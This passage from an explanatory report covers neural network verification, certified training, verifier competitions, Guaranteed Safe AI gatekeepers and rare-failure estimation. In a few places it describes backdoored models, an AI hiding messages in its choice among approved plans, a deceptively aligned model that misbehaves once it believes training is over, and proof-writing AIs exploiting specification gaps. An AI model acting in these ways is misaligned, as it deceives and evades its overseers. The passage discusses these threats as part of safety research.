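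Most of the leading tools now use branch and bound:

1. Calculate a linear bound for the whole set S. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a unit and split the problem into two branches, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative.
3. Calculate new bounds for each branch and discard any branch where they prove the property.
4. Keep splitting the remaining branches until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

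In the motor example, suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of x1 + x2. When the sum is negative, the first unit outputs 0, and the linear bound on the second gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The verifier can discard this branch without splitting the second unit. The other branch has a bound of 3, so it needs one more split, and the proof takes three cases instead of four. In a large network, discarding a branch early can avoid checking an enormous number of cases.

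The most successful tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. CROWN is its method for calculating linear bounds, which works backwards from the output to the inputs. The α stands for adjustable slopes. Any line λz with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z), but some slopes give tighter bounds on the output than others. In the motor example, λ = 1 shows only that y is at least −2, while λ = 0 gives the exact minimum of 0. The tool uses gradient steps to find good slopes for every unit.

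The β lets the bounds use the assumption that defines each branch. In the branch where x1 + x2 is at most 0, an upper bound on x1 + x2 that ignored this assumption would be 2. The tool can subtract β(x1 + x2) from the quantity it is bounding. This never lowers the true value in that branch, so the result is still a valid upper bound, and with β = 1 the bound falls from 2 to 0. Earlier methods had to solve a separate optimisation problem for each branch. With β, a graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of branches at once.

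NeuralSAT, a rival tool, uses a technique from logic solvers. When it finds that a combination of unit states is impossible, it records the combination and skips every later branch that contains it.

### Why exact verification is hard

The Reluplex paper proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if there is a quick way to check a proposed solution. Here, the solution is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly turned into it. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time.

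The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT. The puzzle has variables that can be 0 or 1 and a list of conditions, such as "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". The encoding works as follows:

- For this condition, add the unit ReLU(c − a − b). It outputs 1 if the condition is broken and 0 otherwise. Adding up such units counts the broken conditions.
- The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would allow cheating. For each variable a, add ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1.
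- Ask the verifier to prove that no input makes both totals zero. A counterexample is a solution to the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has none.

A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Such a verifier is very unlikely to exist, but the networks people build in practice aren't necessarily hard to verify. ACAS Xu has up to 10^90 combinations of unit states in theory, yet a good verifier can rule out nearly all of them in large groups. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable: four tools solved all 100 in one competition benchmark, where each puzzle had up to 100 variables.

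A verifier can also stay sound and fast by giving up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best verifiers usually do this on large networks. Its own verifier encloses the possible values in a zonotope, a shape like a box with slanted sides. In the motor example, the possible pairs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 form a diamond, which a zonotope can match exactly but an ordinary box can't.

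One input is enough to show that a network can behave badly, but a proof that no such input exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. So even if no input causes bad behaviour, there may be no proof of this short enough to be practical.

To verify the model with the RSA-2048 backdoor on a set of inputs that includes the factors, a complete verifier would have to find them, which is impractical. A sound but incomplete verifier could answer "unknown". Developers could refuse to use any network without a proof, but they would then need a way to train networks that are both useful and verifiable.

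### Training networks that are easy to verify

Certified training makes verification part of training. Developers calculate an upper bound on the loss over all of S and adjust the weights to lower that bound, instead of searching for the worst input and training on it.

The bound has to be quick to compute because training uses it at every step. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* reports that exact methods could take hours on a single example for a network with a few hundred units. It proposed a method that quickly gave an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, and Kolter and Wong's approach worked for deeper ones. Kolter and Wong's guarantee covered the training images. On new images, their method would detect every attack of the allowed size but also flag some harmless images.

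Certified training can help by producing fewer units whose input might be either positive or negative, since these units cause error in the linear bounds. Suppose training changed the motor network to ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) + ReLU(x1 − x2 + 2). Neither unit's input can now be negative, so neither causes error. The output y is exactly 2·x1 + 4, and the linear bound gives the true maximum of 6 without splitting.

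The drawback is that a network made of predictable units can do less. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks trained with a recent method and then checked with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 has small colour photos in 10 classes, and TinyImageNet has somewhat larger ones in 200:

| Images and largest change allowed | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct for every allowed change | Unresolved |
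|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Even the best of these is about 10 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than networks trained only for accuracy, which get more than 95% of the images right. The loss is much greater when larger changes are allowed.

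The first two rows also show that verification itself can be the bottleneck. The wide network has a lower proved accuracy than the standard network, but more than twice as many unresolved images. If all the unresolved images were safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard network 72.6%, so it is not known which is more robust.

It isn't clear how much accuracy a network has to lose in certified training. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a proof that networks verifiable with interval bounds are in principle as expressive as any others. But the networks the proof constructs are probably exponentially large, so it gives no practical way to build one.

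### What the best tools can prove

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, is the best guide to what verifiers can do. In 2026 the organisers compared 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 cases in 24 groups, and each case had a time limit.

α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It proved the property in 1,982 cases (58.8%) and found counterexamples in 1,182 (35.0%). It gave no answer in 208 (6.2%) and a wrong answer in one. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 cases solved and no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, in third and fourth place, solved 2,679 and 2,637.

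These shares say little about networks in general, because they depend on which cases the organisers included. Small sentence classifiers alone made up almost a third of the cases and more than half of the counterexamples. The winner's results varied a lot between groups:

| Network | Weights | Cases | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
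| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photo classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photo classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 cases for VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 cases allowed changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. A small input set can make a large network easy to verify, and some types of unit are much harder to bound than others.

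Proofs were harder to get than counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, tries a gradient attack and then linear bounds, with no branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

Some counterexamples may not correspond to real failures. The sentence classifiers receive each sentence as a list of 30 numbers, and S is the smallest box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases. A point in that box can count as a counterexample even if no sentence produces it. A proof for the box covers all the paraphrases used to build it, but other ways of saying the same thing may fall outside the box.

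Most of the image cases cover only small changes to one picture. A few of the other groups come closer to covering every situation. One group tests whether a safety property of a control system holds everywhere in a bounded range of states. The systems have two to six state variables, such as position and speed. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. The networks have at most about 4,000 weights, and the proofs assume that the equations describing the controlled system are correct.

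### Wrong answers and proofs that others can check

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so a tool that guessed would need to be right about 94% of the time to break even. On the sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones and scored zero for the whole group. No group's score could fall below zero, so further wrong answers there would not have lowered its score.

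Some wrong answers are invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. A tool called Agate gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. False proofs are more dangerous. They are also harder to catch, because the organisers can expose one only if somebody finds a counterexample.

SobolBox, for example, samples inputs and searches near the most extreme outputs. A "proved" answer means only that it found no violation, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It still got full marks in two groups. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs in all 200 cases, while the next best tool reported 123. The designers of that group had left out cases where an attack succeeded, so few false proofs could be detected there. ACT may be right about all 200, but in a group of 72 cases about distorted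 digits, it gave wrong answers on seven of the eight that have counterexamples.

A better safeguard is a certificate, which is evidence for a separate, much simpler program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker for proofs from Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. It relies on Farkas' lemma, the theorem that if a set of linear constraints is impossible to satisfy, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction. In the first case of the motor example, y = 2·x1. Suppose y could be at least 2.5. Doubling the constraint x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, so 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The checker only has to confirm that the arithmetic in each case is correct and that the cases cover every possibility. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

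### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact numbers, but computers round their results. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

This caused trouble in earlier competitions. To allow for rounding, the organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin. That slightly enlarged the set of inputs, so one tool could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within S. If the output qualified as a counterexample only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner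 and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. The official outputs also come from rounded arithmetic, so borderline cases may still depend on the computer used.

A proof about the network that people actually run has to account for rounding. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor. Another approach verifies the program itself instead of an idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this, from single units to whole networks, each with a known correct answer. A rounding error of one part in a million rarely changes what a network does in practice, but an attacker could search for inputs where it does, and a guarantee for every input has to cover those.

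### Transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of a similar size. The main reason is attention, the step that combines information from different tokens (the words or word fragments in the input). Attention gives each token a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising one token's score lowers every other token's weight, so a verifier can't bound each weight separately without losing precision.

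In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) solved part of this problem exactly. Suppose each score can vary within a known range, and the verifier needs the lowest possible weighted average of some fixed values, one for each token. They proved that the lowest average occurs when every score is at one end of its range. With 49 tokens, that leaves 2^49 combinations, or about 560 trillion. They also proved that an optimal choice gives the tokens with the lowest values their highest possible scores and all the others their lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by value and check only 50 dividing points.

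The method was tested on small transformers that classify handwritten digits. For a model with 16 tokens that only distinguished 0 from 1, the share of correctly classified images that could be certified rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. For a model that distinguished all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2% with the same allowed change. In tests on artificial data, the method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

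Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can give a better bound using only the separate range of each score. Better bounds will have to use the relationships between scores, which takes more computation.

Other work in 2026 dealt with parts of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derived bounds on attention in the first two of its 12 layers, for inputs very close to five samples. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced a mechanism that handles quotation marks in GPT-2 with a simple program, and proved several properties of the result for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2. The approach could still be useful if developers can replace the parts that matter most for safety, but they would then need a separate argument that the remaining parts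 can't cause harm.

### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Memory is another obstacle, because standard verifiers must fit the network and the data for its bounds on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models on several GPUs.

The first splits both the weights and the calculations. On two GPUs, it almost halved the peak memory each one needed, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks it had to use interval bounds for some layers, and the errors grew quickly. The final bounds were off by more than 700 for a network with six layers, compared with about 5 for one with four. Bounds that loose are still sound, but they would rarely prove anything useful.

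The second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. It produced the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used it to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 photo classifiers. Once branching began, however, most of the memory held the adjustable slopes (the α in α,β-CROWN), which this method doesn't split. The number of branches may also grow exponentially, a problem that adding GPUs can't fix.

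### The gap to frontier language models

The largest open language models have around a trillion weights, about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 14 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Verifiers may get much faster, especially now that AI agents can build good ones in two months. But a guarantee for a language model would also have to cover far more inputs.

Local robustness covers only inputs close to one example, so it can't rule out a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Ruling one out would require S to include every prompt the model could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, and real prompts can be many thousands of tokens long.

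Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that can only run the model, without looking inside, may have to try every one of these prompts. They propose translating the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads each token. Standard methods already exist for checking such machines. But they do this only for a transformer with a single layer, and the automaton is an approximation. They use a statistical test to check how closely it matches, so the result holds only with a certain confidence and up to a certain error. (Other probabilistic guarantees for language models come up later.)

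A language model that works as an agent is even harder to verify, because its inputs include its own earlier outputs, web pages and the results of programs it has run. It may produce thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. The verifier would have to bound the whole chain for every web page or program result the model might read, and small errors in the bounds could grow at every step. Even then, it would need a precise statement of which chains of actions are harmful, and nobody has written one for most of the harms that worry people.

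## What should be proved, and who writes the specification?

A verifier can prove that a motor's speed stays below 2.5 because the speed is a number the network produces. It can't prove in the same way that an engineering assistant "causes no harm", because whether the assistant's text leads to an injury depends on soil, steel and the people who carry out the plan. None of these appear in the network's inputs or outputs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

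Developers could prove something simpler, such as that the assistant never mentions explosives. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that such a substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

### Using an overseer as the specification

Christiano suggested three ways around the problem in 2018, and he found none of them satisfactory alone.

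One option is to use an overseer's judgement as the specification, since people can often recognise a harmful output even if they can't define harm. A proof needs a mathematical object, so developers would train a model of the overseer and prove that it would classify nothing the AI system does as harmful. But the overseer model could also fail on rare inputs, so the same problem arises there. Christiano still sees some progress in this approach, because the overseer model doesn't have to run when the system is in use. Even if the system has to answer within a second, the overseer model can take an hour, and developers can use the extra time to make it more reliable.

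Another approach is to build trusted models step by step through amplification, in which copies of an AI system assist a human overseer. Developers who had a trusted model of the human could combine it with verified copies of the AI to get a trusted model of the assisted overseer. They could then verify a stronger AI against that model, use the stronger AI as the new assistant, and repeat. The weak point is the first step, which still requires a trusted model of unaided human judgement. Christiano suggests starting with a narrow range of questions or a weak AI, or replacing the human with a few explicit rules of reasoning.

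Christiano's last suggestion needs no explicit specification. He proposes extending a catastrophe detector to also judge the extra, unreal options that a verifier gives its imaginary adversary, and then searching for an option that the detector flags. With Redwood's injury classifier, an extra option might be a list of numbers halfway between two sentences. Nobody can say whether such a blend describes an injury, so it is unclear what the detector should output. Christiano accepts that the result would be a subtle kind of statistical evidence rather than a certificate in the usual sense.

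Shah objected that most verification methods assume a specification that is quick to query, while this one would take a great deal of computation. Christiano replied that running the overseer model should take only somewhat more computation than running the system itself, so verification should also take only somewhat more. Shah then said he was really concerned about the number of queries, because he expected a worst-case guarantee to need far more of them than training does, especially in a complex environment.

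Christiano thought this might not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. For example, even an untrained network satisfies "never produces a working design for a weapon", because it produces gibberish, but "always gives correct medical advice" is not easy to satisfy. His reply therefore supports guarantees against a few serious harms much better than guarantees of good behaviour in general.

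### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing the outside world mathematically as well. Their name for this family of approaches is Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

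With a world model, developers can specify outcomes ("the bridge stands") instead of only outputs ("the text contains no banned word"). Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Some examples are:

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
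| Specification | The opinions of a group of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search with a known limit on how much it has left uncovered | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

The components don't all have to be equally strong. A system could use exact models of its own sensors and much looser ones of human behaviour. The world model can list everything people might do, without giving probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case.

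*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes using these components to build a gatekeeper between a powerful AI system and the world. AI models help experts write the world model and specification, and also search for proofs. A small, trusted program checks each proof, and the gatekeeper lets the system act only if the check succeeds, so nobody has to understand or trust the powerful system itself.

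### A worked example: balancing an electricity grid

Dalrymple lists grid balancing among the possible early demonstrations. In a much simplified version, an AI system plans how much electricity each power station will produce over the next half hour.

The world model allows demand between 950 and 1,050 megawatts (MW), wind power between 150 and 250 MW, and the failure of at most one power station. The specification requires that any shortfall stay within the 400 MW that standby equipment can supply at once.

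Suppose the AI considers two plans. Both produce 800 MW from power stations, which together with 200 MW of wind would meet a typical demand of 1,000 MW:

| | Two stations at 400 MW each | Four stations at 200 MW each |
|---|---|---|
| Highest demand | 1,050 MW | 1,050 MW |
| Lowest wind power | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Station output after one failure | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Worst shortfall | 500 MW | 300 MW |

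The gatekeeper blocks the plan with two stations and allows the plan with four. The proof is short because the shortfall can only grow when demand rises or wind falls, so the worst case is the highest demand with the lowest wind. A real grid has many more components and more complicated physics, but the proof would have the same purpose.

The guarantee covers only what the world model allows. If two of the four stations depend on the same gas pipeline and fail together, the shortfall is 500 MW and some homes lose power, even though the proof is correct. Small errors in the model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee over n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 100,000, this lower bound is 99.95% for one day of half-hour plans but only about 84% for a year.

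The specification can also be incomplete. This one covers only shortages, so the gatekeeper would approve a plan that ran the dirtiest station next to a town every night.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs of AI safety will only ever be about simplified and uncertain descriptions of the world, not the world itself. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had proofs that its software would run as designed, but no proof that the craft would land safely or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

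The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers this and other objections. Its author agrees that no model is perfect but says that a model can be accurate without being exact. The grid model gives a range for demand rather than a prediction, and the proof holds as long as demand stays within that range. During operation, a monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a simpler backup system if they differ. This would work if demand slowly rose to 1,080 MW, but the switch might come too late if two stations failed in the same second.

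The essay also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber was hard to model, but adding three imaginary springs made the simulation accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a simple model can support good average performance. It is weak evidence for a guarantee because, as the essay acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on the springs' error.

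Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. I think this is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down for others to check.

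### Harms that nobody listed

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would require a perfect account of what we don't know. The essay replies that a specification needn't capture all human values. It can list the conditions to avoid in one setting, and other AI systems can search for gaps in the list.

Another option is to require only that the situation stay recoverable. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, a powerful controller runs alongside a simple, cautious one. Before each action, the verifier checks that the cautious controller could still bring the system back to safety after it. This check only has to cover a couple of steps, which helps with the objection that guarantees will be practical only over short periods. But somebody still has to define "safety", and the cautious controller has to work.

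A capable AI might also hide harmful information in an acceptable answer. If 1,024 grid plans pass the check, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits. A day of half-hour plans can then carry 480 bits, enough for a 60-character message. The proposed remedy is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then send at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, so developers might instead limit how much choice the AI has.

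DNA synthesis shows why the choice of specification matters. Dickson doubts that anyone will build a machine that provably can't make dangerous DNA. The essay's author thinks a proof could be possible without simulating a whole human body. The verifier would check whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and block the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious rule. But the rule would not cover toxin genes, because a toxin can poison someone without any virus entering a cell.

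The essay recommends the approach for areas with well-understood science and no chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. Its author hopes to cover a wide range of uses by building many narrow systems. That could make critical infrastructure much safer, but it leaves out the general-purpose assistants that most people use.

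### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to test these ideas. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow area where using it fully would be worth billions of pounds. He also hoped to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

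The programme has since cancelled an £18 million award for developing specialised AI and moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis from May 2026. She writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

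As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million and invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will attack each system. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Controlling physical systems such as power grids remains a later goal, so the original gatekeeper plan is still largely untested.

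### Proving things about what the AI produces

Software is a natural place to start because developers can prove that a program is correct without proving anything about the AI that wrote it. The proof has to cover only that program's inputs, not every prompt the AI might receive, and if the proof fails, the AI can try again.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust. The specification is that both versions behave the same way and that the new one has none of the security flaws on a given list. A proof would be equally valid whether the AI that wrote the translation was well-meaning, malicious or lucky.

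Formally verified software components have withstood sustained attacks by red teams. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating system core that was tested this way in an American military research programme whose systems included a manned helicopter. But attackers have broken into other verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs didn't cover.

A correct program can also do exactly what someone with bad intentions wants. A proof that a program encrypts every file on a computer holds whether the person running the program is protecting the files or holding them for ransom.

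### Checking an agent's actions

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to do things like copy a file or send an email. A reference monitor is a gatekeeper program with a very small world model. It can intercept each request and block any that breaks a policy.

Policies often depend on uncertain facts, such as whether a file contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy. In the paper's example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and emails it to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

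If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data from A survives is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Adding B gives a total risk of 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on sensitive files, which would raise the 9% to 10%. If the sensitive data from A also survives only when B is harmless, the two risks never overlap and the total is 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second.

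The difference can be much larger. If an agent runs a removal tool with a 10% failure rate twice, the calculated risk of failure is 1%, assuming the two runs fail independently. But the tool may miss the same name both times, which would leave the risk at 10%.

This is another use of distributionally robust optimisation. The imaginary opponent can't change the probability of any single fact, but can choose how the facts depend on one another. An exact calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts, and 30 facts have over a billion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs, which takes 496 numbers. This lets the opponent use some combinations of probabilities that no real set of events could produce, so the limit may be too high, but they prove it is never too low.

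They tested the method on records of agents using command lines and other tools. On one set of 197 records, with a risk limit of 50%, it blocked exactly the actions it should have. A method that assumed independence missed about 30% of the actions it should have blocked. The new method took about 0.2 seconds on average, fast enough to use while an agent works.

"Should have" here means that an exact calculation put the worst-case risk above the limit. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated many of the probabilities at random and left out agent tasks too complex for the exact calculation. The results show that the shortcut is accurate on small problems, but they don't show how often real agents would leak data.

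The method has other limits:

- The worst-case risk grows quickly over long tasks. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the limit reaches 100%, compared with about 63% under independence. The monitor would then block the action whatever risk limit the developers had chosen.
- The failure rates come from tests, so they have all the weaknesses of testing. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make a tool fail more often than it did in those tests.
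- Someone has to describe what every tool does. That is easy for copying a file but impossible to do in advance for a program the agent writes during the task.

The policy is also narrow. A monitor that checks only for leaks will let the agent delete the company's files.

### When proofs become cheap

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees for even simple properties of software required a lot of highly specialised work. AI has begun to do some of this work. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that language models trained with feedback from a proof checker raised the success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for computer-checked proof, from 26% to 63% within a year.

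Ammann hopes for similar progress in software, where the effort of proving a system correct has tended to grow steeply with its size. The teams that ARIA funds are expected to use AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical.

We don't have to trust an AI that writes a proof, because the program that checks the proof can be a few hundred lines of code written by people. As AI gets better at writing proofs, the objection that they will always take too much human labour becomes much weaker, at least for software.

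People still have to choose the statement to be proved, which can take care even when it is far shorter than the proof. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Scientific American (2015), the theorem is fairly simple, but the human proof runs to as many as 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the theorem, without its proof, in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. This still required defining the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. A mistake in one definition could have made the statement false or turned it into a different theorem.

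The same problem affects software. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Rewarding an AI for finished proofs encourages it to exploit such gaps, so careful specifications matter more as proofs become easier to produce.

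Mathematicians agreed on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem centuries before anyone proved it, but there is no comparable agreement on what it means for an AI agent to be safe. Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with proofs, but he says many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. AI can suggest specifications and find cases where they conflict, but someone then has to decide which is right. Ammann expects people's trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people check them.

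Some of these decisions aren't technical. The grid's operators have to decide how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and which districts lose power first. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such limits through collective deliberation, and ARIA is funding research on how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Operators can use a proof to show that a plan meets the chosen limit, but not to decide what the limit should be.

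## How can the chance of a failure that has never been seen be measured?

Nobody can prove that a large language model will never cause a catastrophe, but it may be possible to estimate how likely one is. The probability of a very rare and very harmful outcome is called tail risk, and ordinary testing can't measure it. A million random tests would almost certainly find no failures, whether the model fails on one input in 10^10 or one in 10^20.

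The difference matters because use can far exceed testing, and distribution shift can make rare inputs common.

An estimate might expose deceptive alignment. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to any input the model might meet in use. Suppose one input in 10^12 from this distribution would convince a deceptive model that training is over, and the model misbehaves on those inputs. Its failure rate is then about 10^-12. A more careful model would have a lower rate, but not zero, because it must act on some signal to carry out its plan. A well-meaning model could cause a catastrophe only by accident, perhaps at a rate of 10^-30 if the definition of catastrophe is strict enough. These rates are invented, but with a gap this large, even an estimate that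 was wrong by a factor of a million could distinguish the two models.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means testing rare cases more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the distribution the developers care about, and q(x) its probability in a distribution they choose for testing. Then:

probability of failure = the average, over inputs drawn from q, of { p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, and 0 otherwise }

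If testers make an input 1,000 times more likely, a failure on it counts a thousandth as much. The estimated chance of failure is correct on average as long as the testers' distribution, q, gives some probability to every failing input that can occur under the original distribution, p.

Suppose one in a million requests to an engineering assistant concerns a certain solvent. The assistant gives a catastrophic answer to 20% of these requests and to no others, so its failure rate is 2 × 10^-7. A thousand ordinary tests would have only a 0.02% chance of finding a failure. The testers therefore draw half of their 1,000 tests from requests about the solvent and the other half from ordinary requests. About 100 tests fail. Each failure is weighted by the share of solvent requests in ordinary use divided by their share in the tests, which is 10^-6/0.5 = 2 × 10^-6. The estimated failure rate is 100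 × 2 × 10^-6/1,000 = 2 × 10^-7, which matches the true rate.

Suppose the assistant also fails on every request about another, equally rare solvent that the testers don't know about. The true rate is then 1.2 × 10^-6, but there is a 99.95% chance that the tests include no request about the other solvent. In that case the estimate stays at about 2 × 10^-7, six times too low. If the tests do include one such request, its weight is 2 and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, more than 1,600 times too high. The method is correct on average only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. In practice, testers who overlook a kind of failure will probably get an estimate that is too low but looks stable.

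### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton chose a task in which they could check their estimates against the true values. Their stand-in for a catastrophe was a language model picking a particular token t to follow a random string of tokens. The model always picked the token with the highest score, so only the input was random.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight kinds of input included hexadecimal digits, scrambled English words and fragments of Python code. Each token was independent of the others, so the inputs rarely made sense.

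To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. For each model and kind of input, they then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so random sampling would usually find no input that produced the target token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling:

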